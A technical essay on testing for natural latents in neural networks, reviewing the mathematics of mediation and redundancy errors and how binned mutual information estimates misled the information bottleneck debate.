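# Testing for natural latents in trained neural networks without mutual information estimation artifacts

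## Natural latents and the two errors a test would measure

A natural latent is a variable that captures what two parts of a system have in common and that an observer can work out from either part alone. Temperature is the usual example. Two separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so an observer can measure it from either chunk. Once the observer knows it, the molecules in one chunk give no further help in predicting the molecules in the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea, largely in posts on the forum LessWrong, to address a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures. If one model is a person's mind and the other is a neural network, what would guarantee that a concept in one has a counterpart in the other?

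Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that a natural latent has such a guarantee and that, without further assumptions, nothing else does. Their theorems also cover approximate natural latents, the only kind likely to occur in a trained network. For these, the guarantee weakens as two errors grow, one for each of the two conditions in the definition. Both errors are quantities of information, so this section defines those quantities first.

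### Information in bits

*Simulating Noisy Channel Interaction* (2014) gives the standard definitions with logarithms to base 2, so every quantity is in bits. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain X is, and equals the sum over outcomes of p(x) log(1/p(x)). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Suppose A is a fair coin flip and B is a friend's report of the result, which is wrong one time in ten. Whichever side the friend reports, there is a 90% chance that the coin landed that way, so H(A|B) is 0.47 bits. The mutual information I(A;B) is H(A) − H(A|B), which here is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It is symmetric, so I(A;B) = I(B;A).

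Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is the information A and B share once C is known. If two friends report on the same coin and make their mistakes independently, their reports share 0.32 bits. Given the coin, the reports share nothing, because only each friend's own mistakes remain. Conditioning can also create a dependence. Two independent fair coins share no information, but someone who knows whether they match can infer either coin from the other, so the conditional mutual information is one bit.

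The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P||Q) is the average of log(P/Q) when outcomes come from P. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode those outcomes with a code designed for Q instead of P. Treating the 90/10 coin as fair takes 0.53 extra bits per flip. That figure matches the friend's report because mutual information is the average KL divergence between what one believes about A after seeing B and what one believed before.

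Most of the later arguments rely on the chain rule, I(A;B,D|C) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;D|B,C), which *Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (A Survey)* (2015) sets out. No term can be negative, so adding a variable to one side never lowers the conditional mutual information.

### Mediation and redundancy

The earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) defines a latent Λ over observables X1 and X2 by a conditional distribution P[Λ|X1,X2], which is a rule for drawing a value of Λ given the observables. A latent therefore need not be a thing in the world. If the observables are rolls of a die and the latent is its bias, the rule maps the rolls to a posterior distribution over the bias. Agents who agree about the observables can each add their own latents. Any function of a network's activations, with or without added noise, is also a latent, so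 candidates are very easy to produce.

Λ *mediates* between X1 and X2 if the two are independent given Λ. Early rolls of a die of unknown bias help to predict later ones, but only through what they reveal about the bias, so the bias mediates. For the approximate case Wentworth and Lorell take the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if mediation were exact:

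ε ≥ D( P[Λ,X1,X2] || P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ] )

With two observables, the mediation error is the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ), which is the information that the observables still share once Λ is known. The true distribution factors as P[Λ] P[X1,X2|Λ], so P[Λ] cancels inside the logarithm. This leaves the average of log( P[X1,X2|Λ] / (P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]) ), which is the definition of I(X1;X2|Λ).

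Λ is *redundant* over X1 and X2 if each of them determines it, meaning that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the observables are small patches of pixels in a picture of a bike, and the latent is the bike's colour, which any one patch shows. For approximate redundancy, they require H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε. These bounds come from the same KL recipe. X1 determines Λ exactly when X1 mediates between Λ and a second copy of Λ, and the divergence for that condition is H(Λ|X1).

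A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Exact ones exist only in the rather special case where some fact can be computed with certainty from either observable alone and the observables are independent given that fact. A reader's comment on a post by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) gives an example in which two random strings of 2k bits have the same first k bits and their other bits are independent. The shared first half is an exact natural latent, with every error zero.

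Two latents are available for any observables. The constant latent always takes the same value, so it is perfectly redundant, but its mediation error is all of I(X1;X2), which is k bits for the strings. The copy latent, Λ = X1, mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error is H(X1|X2), again k bits. As Harwood and Gillen point out, some latent therefore always has a worst error no larger than the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1), however little structure there is to find. For two flips of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, that smallest number is about 0.08 bits, and the constant latent achieves it, so an error of 0.08 bits in that setting is not evidence of structure.

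### Redundancy with and without noise

H(Λ|X1) is a demanding measure because it counts every bit of Λ that X1 does not determine. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a milder condition, which requires only that the second observable add almost nothing about Λ once the first is known, that is, I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε, and the same with X1 and X2 exchanged. This conditional mutual information is the stochastic redundancy error, and H(Λ|Xi) is the deterministic one. Since I(Λ;X2|X1) equals H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2), it cannot exceed H(Λ|X1), so a latent that passes the deterministic test also passes the stochastic test.

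The converse fails, and noise is the simplest way to see it. Let N be a random quantity that has nothing to do with Λ or the observables, and append it to form the latent (Λ,N). By the chain rule,

I(Λ,N;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(N;X2|X1,Λ) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + 0

so the stochastic error does not move. The mediation error does not move either. The deterministic error, though, rises from H(Λ|X1) to H(Λ|X1) + H(N). If N is the roll of a fair die, that adds 2.6 bits which no amount of looking at X1 will recover. *Natural Latents: The Math* has a coin's bias accompanied by the rainfall in Honolulu on a given day in 2033, and the pair is as good a stochastic natural latent over the coin's flips as the bias alone.

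A latent can be noisy without an appended variable. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a post whose proof later turned out to have a faulty step, imagines a bathroom where the temperature determines both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, so the stochastic error is small. Neither observation comes close to determining the temperature, so the deterministic error is large. If fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature, each observation does determine whether the bathroom is above or below it.

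The difference matters for translation because two agents could hold stochastic natural latents over the same observables, each with private noise that the other cannot reconstruct. In the March 2025 version of their paper, which used stochastic latents, Wentworth and Lorell said that one agent's latents "can be faithfully expressed in terms of" the other's. In the September version, they use deterministic latents and say that one agent's latents are a function of the other's. But the stochastic conditions amount to three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and Wentworth and Lorell consider such triples relatively easy to look for in data. A machine-checked proof from August 2026 also shows that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is larger by at most a constant factor.

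### The theorem and its error

Suppose that Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and that some other latent Λ′ is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that Λ then determines Λ′. They picture Λ as a pipe, the only route by which information gets from one observable to the other. Λ′ is present at both ends, so it must have gone through the pipe. In the approximate case,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

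where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red the redundancy error of Λ′.

Their proof starts from the mediation diagram, in which Λ points to X1 and X2, and attaches a copy of Λ′ to each observable. Each copy adds at most ε_red to the error, by a lemma that *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced. Removing X1 and X2 leaves Λ mediating between the two copies of Λ′, and the error of that diagram is H(Λ′|Λ).

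The same bound takes three lines of ordinary information theory. The uncertainty H(Λ′|Λ) is the part that X1 would resolve plus the part it would leave, and the part it would leave is at most H(Λ′|X1):

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1)

Adding X2 beside Λ′ cannot lower the information, and the chain rule then splits it:

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X2), so H(Λ′|Λ) is no larger than the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. The factor of 2 appears only when one replaces both redundancy errors with the larger one. *Approximate Implication for PGMs* studies when an exact rule about independence and determination can be relaxed to a linear inequality between errors, and calls the multiplier in that inequality the approximation factor. The factor here is 1 when the three errors are counted separately.

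Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the distribution of X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's only mediates, the theorem bounds the entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's by Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. Alice's mediation error does not appear in that bound, but it matters when bounding the entropy of Bob's latent given hers. If both latents are natural, each approximately determines the other. Redundancy is also necessary for Alice's guarantee to hold whichever mediator Bob uses. X1 and X2 are each perfect mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent, and Alice's latent would therefore have to be a function of X1 and also a function of X2.

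### A coin flipped two thousand times

Wentworth and Lorell work out one example numerically. Carol has a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She flips it 1000 times and takes the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips. The bias mediates exactly between them because the flips are independent given the bias.

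The median of the first batch is the candidate for redundancy. X1 determines it, and X2 nearly always does, failing only when the coin is so close to fair that the two batches may disagree. Summing over all 1001 × 1001 pairs of head counts gives H(median|X2) = 0.058 bits. A rough estimate agrees with this figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful region around one half covers about 6% of the prior, and in that region X2 leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the median.

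With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is exactly zero. The true value of H(median|bias) is about 0.04 bits, so even the looser bound is within a factor of three.

However, the median is not a natural latent. It is the redundant variable in this example, and the bias is the mediator. The table gives both kinds of error for several latents over Carol's flips. Only the 0.058 is Wentworth and Lorell's figure. The other nonzero finite values follow from the same prior, with a normal approximation to the head counts. Each redundancy column shows the worse of the two errors.

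| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Deterministic redundancy error (bits) | Stochastic redundancy error (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of first batch | 2.9 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Heads in first batch | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Heads in both batches together | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Exact bias | 0 | infinite | 0.5 |

The median accounts for about one of the 3.9 bits the two batches share, yet it would have passed a test of redundancy alone. The total number of heads does worse than the constant latent on both errors, even though it looks like an excellent estimate of the bias. Anyone who knows the total and one batch's count can subtract to get the other's, so conditioning on the total creates a dependence between the batches, as with the two matching coins. *Natural Latents: The Math* warns about this problem in the case of a die and attributes it to the low-order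 digits of the average. A bias drawn at random from the posterior avoids the problem because it has noise in those digits.

The exact bias mediates perfectly, but its deterministic error is infinite, because it is a real number with infinitely many digits and a thousand flips fix only the first few. Rounding makes that error finite but introduces some mediation error, and coarser rounding lowers the first while raising the second. The stochastic error of the exact bias stays at half a bit however long the batches are, because a second batch of equal length always narrows the estimate by the same factor.

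### The same roles inside a network

A network can fit this setup in more than one way. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) takes the observables from the data. In its example, Alice thinks a stream of numbers comes from a biased die, and Bob is a large neural network trained on the same stream. X1 is the first hundred numbers and X2 is the next hundred. If a researcher finds activations in the network that approximately mediate between the two blocks, those activations must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with much else. If the researcher can estimate the values of some directions in activation space from either block alone, the bias must contain the information those directions encode. Activations that pass both tests are approximately equivalent to Alice's concept of the bias.

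The observables can also be a network's internal activations. X1 and X2 might be a vision model's activation vectors at two patches of one image, and Λ might be the rounded activation along some direction or a cluster label. In a language model, X1 and X2 might be the activations over two paragraphs of one document. The document's language would then be nearly redundant, since it can be inferred from either paragraph, but it would be a poor mediator, since the paragraphs share far more than their language. Two large blocks are usually better than many small ones because the proven bound grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend splitting a thousand die rolls into two halves of five hundred for that reason.

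This is not yet enough to apply the theorems. They give an upper bound on H(Λ′|Λ), which is informative only if it is below H(Λ′), since H(Λ′|Λ) can never exceed H(Λ′). For example, if half the documents are in French and half in English, the language label carries one bit, so a bound of 1.5 bits on the remaining uncertainty adds nothing. Whether the bound is 0.1 bits or 1.5 depends entirely on the two errors, which can't be determined from the architecture or from how a feature looks.

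Carol's errors were easy to compute because her example specifies its probability distribution. For a network, there are only samples of vectors with hundreds or thousands of continuous coordinates. Continuity is a further problem because, according to the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the mutual information between a variable and itself is its entropy if the variable is discrete and infinite otherwise. Researchers who tried to measure comparable quantities in the dispute over the information bottleneck, a theory of how networks learn, got answers that depended on how they binned the activations.

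## How mutual information measurements misled the information bottleneck debate

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a method for summarising an input X in order to predict a label Y. The goal is a representation T that carries as little information about the input, I(X;T), as possible for a given amount of information about the label, I(T;Y). In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a deep network approach this optimum. Testing that required measuring how many bits a layer's activations carry, and much of the dispute that followed was about how to measure them.

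### Fitting and compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes. The standard network had seven fully connected hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The 4096 possible inputs were equally likely and carried about 0.99 bits about the label. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin number, and counted how often each pattern of bin numbers occurred over the 4096 inputs. A given input always produces the same activations, so I(X;T) for a binned layer is the entropy of its bin pattern.

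They plotted each layer as a point on a graph called the information plane, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and followed the points through training. The information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the training data. The information about the input then fell over thousands of further passes. Fifty networks with different random starting weights followed nearly the same paths.

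Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these two phases fitting and compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. They also believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. The theory was attractive because it would have explained why large networks do well on examples they have never seen.

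### Why the exact values could not have moved

Suppose that a neuron's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the input determines it exactly. With two equal bins, the binned activation carries 1 bit about the input. With four it carries 2 bits, and with 2^k it carries k bits. The unbinned activation carries at least as much as any binned version, so its information about the input is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this is true before, during and after training for any deterministic network with continuous inputs and an activation function such as tanh.

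The 2017 inputs were discrete, so the exact value of I(X;T) is finite, but it is no more useful because it never changes. Since tanh is strictly increasing, different inputs give different activations, except for a set of weights that has probability zero. Each layer's activations therefore identify the input, and I(X;T) equals H(X), or 12 bits, in every layer throughout training. The activations also carry all of the input's information about the label, so I(T;Y) stays at 0.99 bits. In exact arithmetic, every layer would stay at the same point of the information plane, and neither phase could appear.

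Computers round numbers, so in principle a network can lose information. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues checked how much this matters by binning at full machine precision. The mutual information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. Only the smallest layers nearest the output lost information, near the end of training, when some tanh outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that rounding merged them. The large falls in the 2017 plots must therefore have come from the 30 bins.

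### One neuron, five weights

Saxe and colleagues explained the falls with a network small enough to solve exactly. The input X is a standard Gaussian, a single weight w multiplies it, and the neuron applies its activation function f to the product. T is the bin in which the activation f(wX) lands. Then

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of landing in bin i. When f is increasing and w is positive, p_i is the probability that X lies between f⁻¹(b_i)/w and f⁻¹(b_{i+1})/w, with b_i and b_{i+1} the edges of the bin.

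The top bin of a tanh neuron covers activations from 14/15 to 1. Tanh reaches 14/15 when its argument is 1.68, so at a weight of 1 the bin collects the 4.6% of inputs above 1.68. At a weight of 10, it collects the 43% of inputs above 0.168.

The table evaluates the formula at five weights for tanh and for the ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Saxe and colleagues plotted curves for both functions, and the values here are calculated from their formula. The tanh column uses 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The ReLU column uses bins of the same width with no upper limit.

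| Weight | Binned information, tanh (bits) | Binned information, ReLU (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At the smallest weight, every tanh activation lies in one of the two bins next to zero, so T gives only the sign of the input. At a weight of 1, the activations fill the 30 bins almost evenly, and the entropy is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Larger weights push nearly all activations to the two ends of the range, so T again gives little more than the sign. With the ReLU, half the inputs always give zero. The activations for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, which adds about 1.7 bits of entropy for each tenfold increase.

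The exact information is infinite in all ten cases. Weights usually start small and grow during training, because a tanh network with small weights is almost linear and can't compute much. Training therefore moves a tanh neuron down the table, so its binned information rises and then falls whether or not the network has discarded anything.

Whether the neuron's measured information rises or falls as the weight grows depends on the bins. Saxe and colleagues also tried bins of equal width in wX, the input to the tanh, instead of in the neuron's output. If 30 such bins cover the range from −50 to 50, the measured information rises from 1.0 bits at a weight of 1 to 3.6 bits at a weight of 10, while in the table it falls from 4.9 to 2.0 bits over the same range of weights. When Saxe and colleagues applied bins of this sort to the full 2017 network, compression disappeared from most layers.

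### Tests on whole networks

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, using 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations in training. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a larger network and a method that adds Gaussian noise to the activations instead of binning them. A third method, based on distances between neighbouring activations, gave the same result. These checks suggest that a crude estimator did not cause the problem. Each method needs an assumption about noise or resolution to give a finite answer, and under the usual assumptions tanh networks compress as their neurons saturate.

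Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposal that random batches cause compression. They trained networks using the whole training set for every update, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Compression and good generalization also occurred separately. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data overfitted while they compressed, whereas ReLU networks generalized well without compressing.

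One of their experiments partly supports the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and later fell, even though its total information about the input showed no compression. The decrease happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. So a network can discard information it doesn't need even when I(X;T) for the whole input does not fall.

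### Clusters under another name

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted to measure a quantity that could change, so they added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. Information about the input is then finite, and its measured value describes the network as it runs. Moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly. On the digits, a noise-free network made 50 errors on average, compared with 51 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2200 at 0.5.

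Mutual information did rise and then fall in a noisy tanh version of the 2017 network, so compression can be real. It fell because activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart.

A single noisy neuron from the same paper shows how this works. It has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and only the last belongs to the second class. At the start the weight is zero, so all four activations coincide and the neuron carries no information. As the weight grows, the activations separate. Four well-separated activations carry 2 bits. Further growth pushes three of them together at the lower end of tanh, leaving one cluster with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, which together carry 0.81 bits.

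With larger noise, the three activations are never distinguishable, so mutual information only rises as the two classes separate. Even when noise is part of the network, its size can determine whether compression appears.

Goldfeld and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most neurons from saturating. Clustering and compression both disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. They also computed the binned entropy of the noisy networks. Its values differed from the mutual information, but the two rose and fell together. They concluded that the earlier experiments on deterministic networks had tracked clustering. This seems right, and it means that the 2017 plots showed a real effect, the clustering of inputs from the same class, mislabelled as a loss of information.

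Binned entropy is also an unreliable measure of clustering. In a convolutional network for the digits, Goldfeld and colleagues used just two bins per neuron and still got about log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer throughout training, because almost every one of the 10,000 test images had its own pattern. Distances between activations showed clear clustering in the same network, but the layers had so many neurons that the binned entropy stayed near its maximum.

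### Estimates that break the rules of information

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulated twenty entries from the information plane literature. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Geiger argued that much of this conflict was superficial, because the studies used different estimators and plotted different things under the same axis labels.

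Some of the estimates could not have been values of mutual information. By the data processing inequality, if layer T₂ is computed from layer T₁ alone, T₂ cannot carry more information about the input than T₁ does. Geiger found published information planes that appeared to violate this inequality. In one network, a layer of 2 neurons fed a layer of 12, and the estimate for the 12-neuron layer was higher throughout training.

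Binning can make information appear to increase from one layer to the next. Suppose two equally likely inputs give activations of 0.01 and 0.03 in one layer, and the next layer multiplies them by 25. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, both of the first layer's values fall in the same bin, so its binned information is zero. The next layer's values, 0.25 and 0.75, fall in different bins and give 1 bit. The first layer's raw activations, which the next layer received, already distinguished the two inputs, but the binning used in the analysis hid the difference.

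Estimated values for a layer's information about the label could also be mathematically impossible. Geiger cites a digit classifier with a reported accuracy of 96.93% whose last layer was estimated to have 1 bit of information about the digit. If the ten digits are equally common, Fano's inequality, which relates accuracy to information, implies that the layer must have at least 3.0 bits.

### The case for the defence

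Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected this criticism of their work in the public review forum for Saxe and colleagues' conference submission. They replied that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they produced a ReLU network that did show two phases.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version of this objection. The largest activations in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and stages of training, so using one set of bins for the whole run may put all of a layer's activations in the lowest bin. They chose new bins for each layer at each stage so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With these bins, some ReLU networks showed compression, others showed only fitting, and others showed neither, although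 the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 networks, the ReLU curves were nearly flat. Compression was associated with better generalization only in the last layer.

This answers the claim that compression requires a saturating activation function, but it does not recover the original theory, in which compression was a general phase of training. Adaptive binning is also a different measurement. With 30 bins that each hold an equal share of the inputs, the single tanh neuron above would give 4.9 bits at every weight. As the weight grows, the neuron's measured information therefore rises and then falls, only rises, or stays constant, depending on which of three reasonable binning rules is used.

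A more principled defence treats noise as part of the model. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted in 2017 that mutual information ignores how complicated a deterministic function is, and proposed fixing this by adding a little noise and interpreting a neuron's output as a probability. Binning acts roughly like noise of a fixed size, so one could read the 2017 curves as measuring how robust the representation is to such noise. Saxe and colleagues replied that the networks contained no such noise in training or testing, and that nobody had shown why robustness to it should matter for generalization.

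They also showed that the noisy quantity depends on properties of a network that don't affect its output. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ computes the same function whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. To measure information, we can assume that the middle value has Gaussian noise with variance 1. For a standard Gaussian input, the mutual information between the input and the noisy middle value is then ½ log₂(1 + w₁²), which is 0.5 bits in the first network and 3.3 bits in the second. Exact mutual information would not change under this rescaling, and that invariance was one of the main reasons for using it.

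Defenders can also cite a proven bound on generalization error, mentioned by Geiger, that contains an estimate of I(X;T) from the data and applies to inputs with finitely many values. Such a bound could give a binned quantity a legitimate use. But if T is the binned layer, the bound would naturally apply to a classifier that receives the bins, whereas the rest of a real network receives the unbinned activations. A bound also doesn't show that compression caused any particular network to perform well. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

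### Networks whose information is finite

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, tried to settle the matter by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values. Each layer passed its rounded values to the next, so the bins used to measure information were also part of the network's computation. For the 2017 task, they had all 4096 inputs, so they could calculate the information exactly.

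Both tanh and ReLU networks compressed in the output layer. The tanh network's last hidden layer also compressed, but none of the ReLU network's hidden layers did. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the first results "were not artifacts of binning" but that Saxe and colleagues were right about the ReLU.

Lorenzen and colleagues' result on artifacts shows that a tanh network with coarse activations can lose information, but it doesn't establish that binned entropy measures information loss in an ordinary tanh network. They found large differences when they binned ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins. With 30 bins, the ReLU network's estimates violated the data processing inequality.

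The exact method also revealed little about more accurate networks. On the handwritten digits, it produced a useful information plane for a network with a two-neuron layer, which reached about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but their information stayed at its maximum.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and used neurons with only two possible outputs. Their paper is mainly valuable for its results on sample size. The plug-in estimate of entropy treats the frequencies in a sample as if they were the true probabilities. A sample of N items cannot contain more than N different patterns, so the estimate can never exceed log₂ N. To test this, they drew 1000 samples of independent random bits, whose true entropy they knew. The estimates began to fall short at around seven or eight bits and levelled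 off near log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing.

They calculate that 10,000 test images are enough for a reliable estimate with a layer of about ten binary neurons. An earlier study of binary networks had used layers of 20 neurons. For a layer of eight neurons with 256 values each, as in the quantized networks, they calculate that a reliable estimate could need about 10³⁵ samples. This objection applies to the digit experiments of Lorenzen and colleagues, where the images are a sample from a larger population. It doesn't affect their results on the 2017 task, because the 4096 inputs are the whole population and the frequencies are therefore the probabilities.

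Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks and concentrated on layers small enough to measure. Compression was common, and in most experiments information ended at least 25% below its peak. The rank correlation between a layer's final information and accuracy had no consistent sign, ranging from −0.76 to 0.86 across groups of networks. A network can have a compressed representation because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn much.

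### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent general accounts mostly follow the critics. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, presents his original 2017 paper alongside his later work with Alexander Alemi on infinitely wide networks, which according to Geiger found no compression. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression in tanh networks "was not a genuine information-theoretic effect" and reformulates the theory. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators that are very sensitive to their settings. The critics' account also appears in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), which describes binned estimates as tracking geometric clustering.

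Researchers now also estimate mutual information in language models, and some still claim that networks compress their input. *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as compressing their input into task-specific spaces, based on estimated mutual information. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report both phases, fitting and then compression, in the training of the open model OLMo2 7B. They found that smaller models struggled to compress late in training. Across 47 models, the measured information about human preferences correlated at 0.76 with performance on other tasks.

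Conklin and colleagues use a soft form of binning. They scale every activation vector to length one, which places the vectors on a sphere, and scatter random reference points over that sphere. For each vector, they divide a total weight of one among the points, giving more to points in a similar direction. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weight concentrates. They then use the entropy of the average weights in place of the entropy of the bins. For X they mostly use single tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, because most longer contexts occur only once in the data.

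This choice keeps the quantity being estimated finite, because a layer's information about a token cannot exceed the token's entropy. The exact value could still be constant, because it equals the token's entropy as long as the token can be recovered perfectly from the layer's activations. In that case, a fall in the soft estimate would mean that the vectors for different tokens had moved closer in direction, relative to the reference points and the temperature. Conklin and colleagues calibrate the temperature to help compare models of different widths, but the estimate still depends on the temperature chosen. Its correlation with performance is good evidence that the estimate is useful, but weaker evidence that it equals the mutual information.

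Language models also may not compress much. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that their late layers contain very rich information and that residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, tend to inhibit compression.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output, instead of estimating mutual information. They report the share of variance the decoder recovers on images it has not seen. Excluding layers that operate on a single pixel position, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer of seven of the nine image classifiers they tested, but only 10% to 40% of it at the last. They note that this measure is not Shannon information, since a different decoder might recover more. Its practical advantage over binned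 information is that rescaling a layer's output doesn't change the score, because their main decoder is linear.

### Three failures to avoid

Better estimation would have cured only some of what went wrong. A test for natural latents could fail in the same three ways:

- The target can be degenerate. In a deterministic network, I(X;T) was infinite or constant, so even a perfect estimator could not have found a change in it. The deterministic redundancy error of a real-valued latent can also be infinite, as it was for the exact bias of Carol's coin.
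- The answer can depend on the measuring device. The choice of bins or noise changed the direction of the curves as well as their height. If an error of 0.1 bits becomes 2 bits when someone rescales a layer, it can't support a theorem about what two networks share.
- A finite sample can bias the estimate, and in either direction. The plug-in entropy of a wide layer is too low. But for two unrelated wide layers, nearly every sample has its own pattern in each, so the plug-in estimate of their mutual information comes out near log₂ N when the true value is zero.

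## Raw and binned activations: how meaningless latents pass the test

The obvious test for natural latents in a network will find a perfect but meaningless one. This test runs a dataset through the network, records the activations at two places, and computes both errors as if the dataset were the whole population.

### Fifty thousand distinct photographs

Suppose the dataset has 50,000 photographs, and X1 and X2 are an image network's activation vectors at two patches of the same photograph. Each vector has hundreds of real-valued coordinates, so no two photographs give exactly the same vector at either patch. If every photograph is equally likely, the choice of photograph has an entropy of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

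X1 and X2 each identify the photograph they came from, so any latent that is a function of the photograph has a redundancy error of exactly zero. Such latents include whether the picture contains a dog, whether the file size in bytes is odd, and the recorded result of a coin tossed once for each photograph.

Mediation rules out most of these. Once Λ is known, X1 still identifies the photograph and therefore X2, so the two observables share everything about the photograph that Λ leaves open:

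I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(photograph|Λ) = 15.6 − H(Λ)

Conditioning on the recorded coin toss leaves 14.6 bits of mutual information, while conditioning on the photograph's row number in the dataset leaves none, so the row number is an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so the row number is also the only one, up to relabelling.

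The argument doesn't depend on training, so a network with random weights gives the same result. The theorem is still correct. In a world that contains only these 50,000 photographs, the row number is what the two patches have in common, and any two networks run on the dataset share it. But a new photograph has no row number, so the result can't help anyone translate a concept from one network to another.

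Binning can remedy this by giving different photographs the same value, but it doesn't always work. In the digit network of Goldfeld and colleagues, almost every image still had its own pattern even when each neuron had only two bins.

### The error that a trivial latent always achieves

The constant latent and the copies of X1 and X2 are trivial latents, available for any pair of observables. The best of the three always achieves the bound of Harwood and Gillen,

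min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

The constant latent does well when the observables are nearly independent, and the copy latents do well when one observable nearly determines the other.

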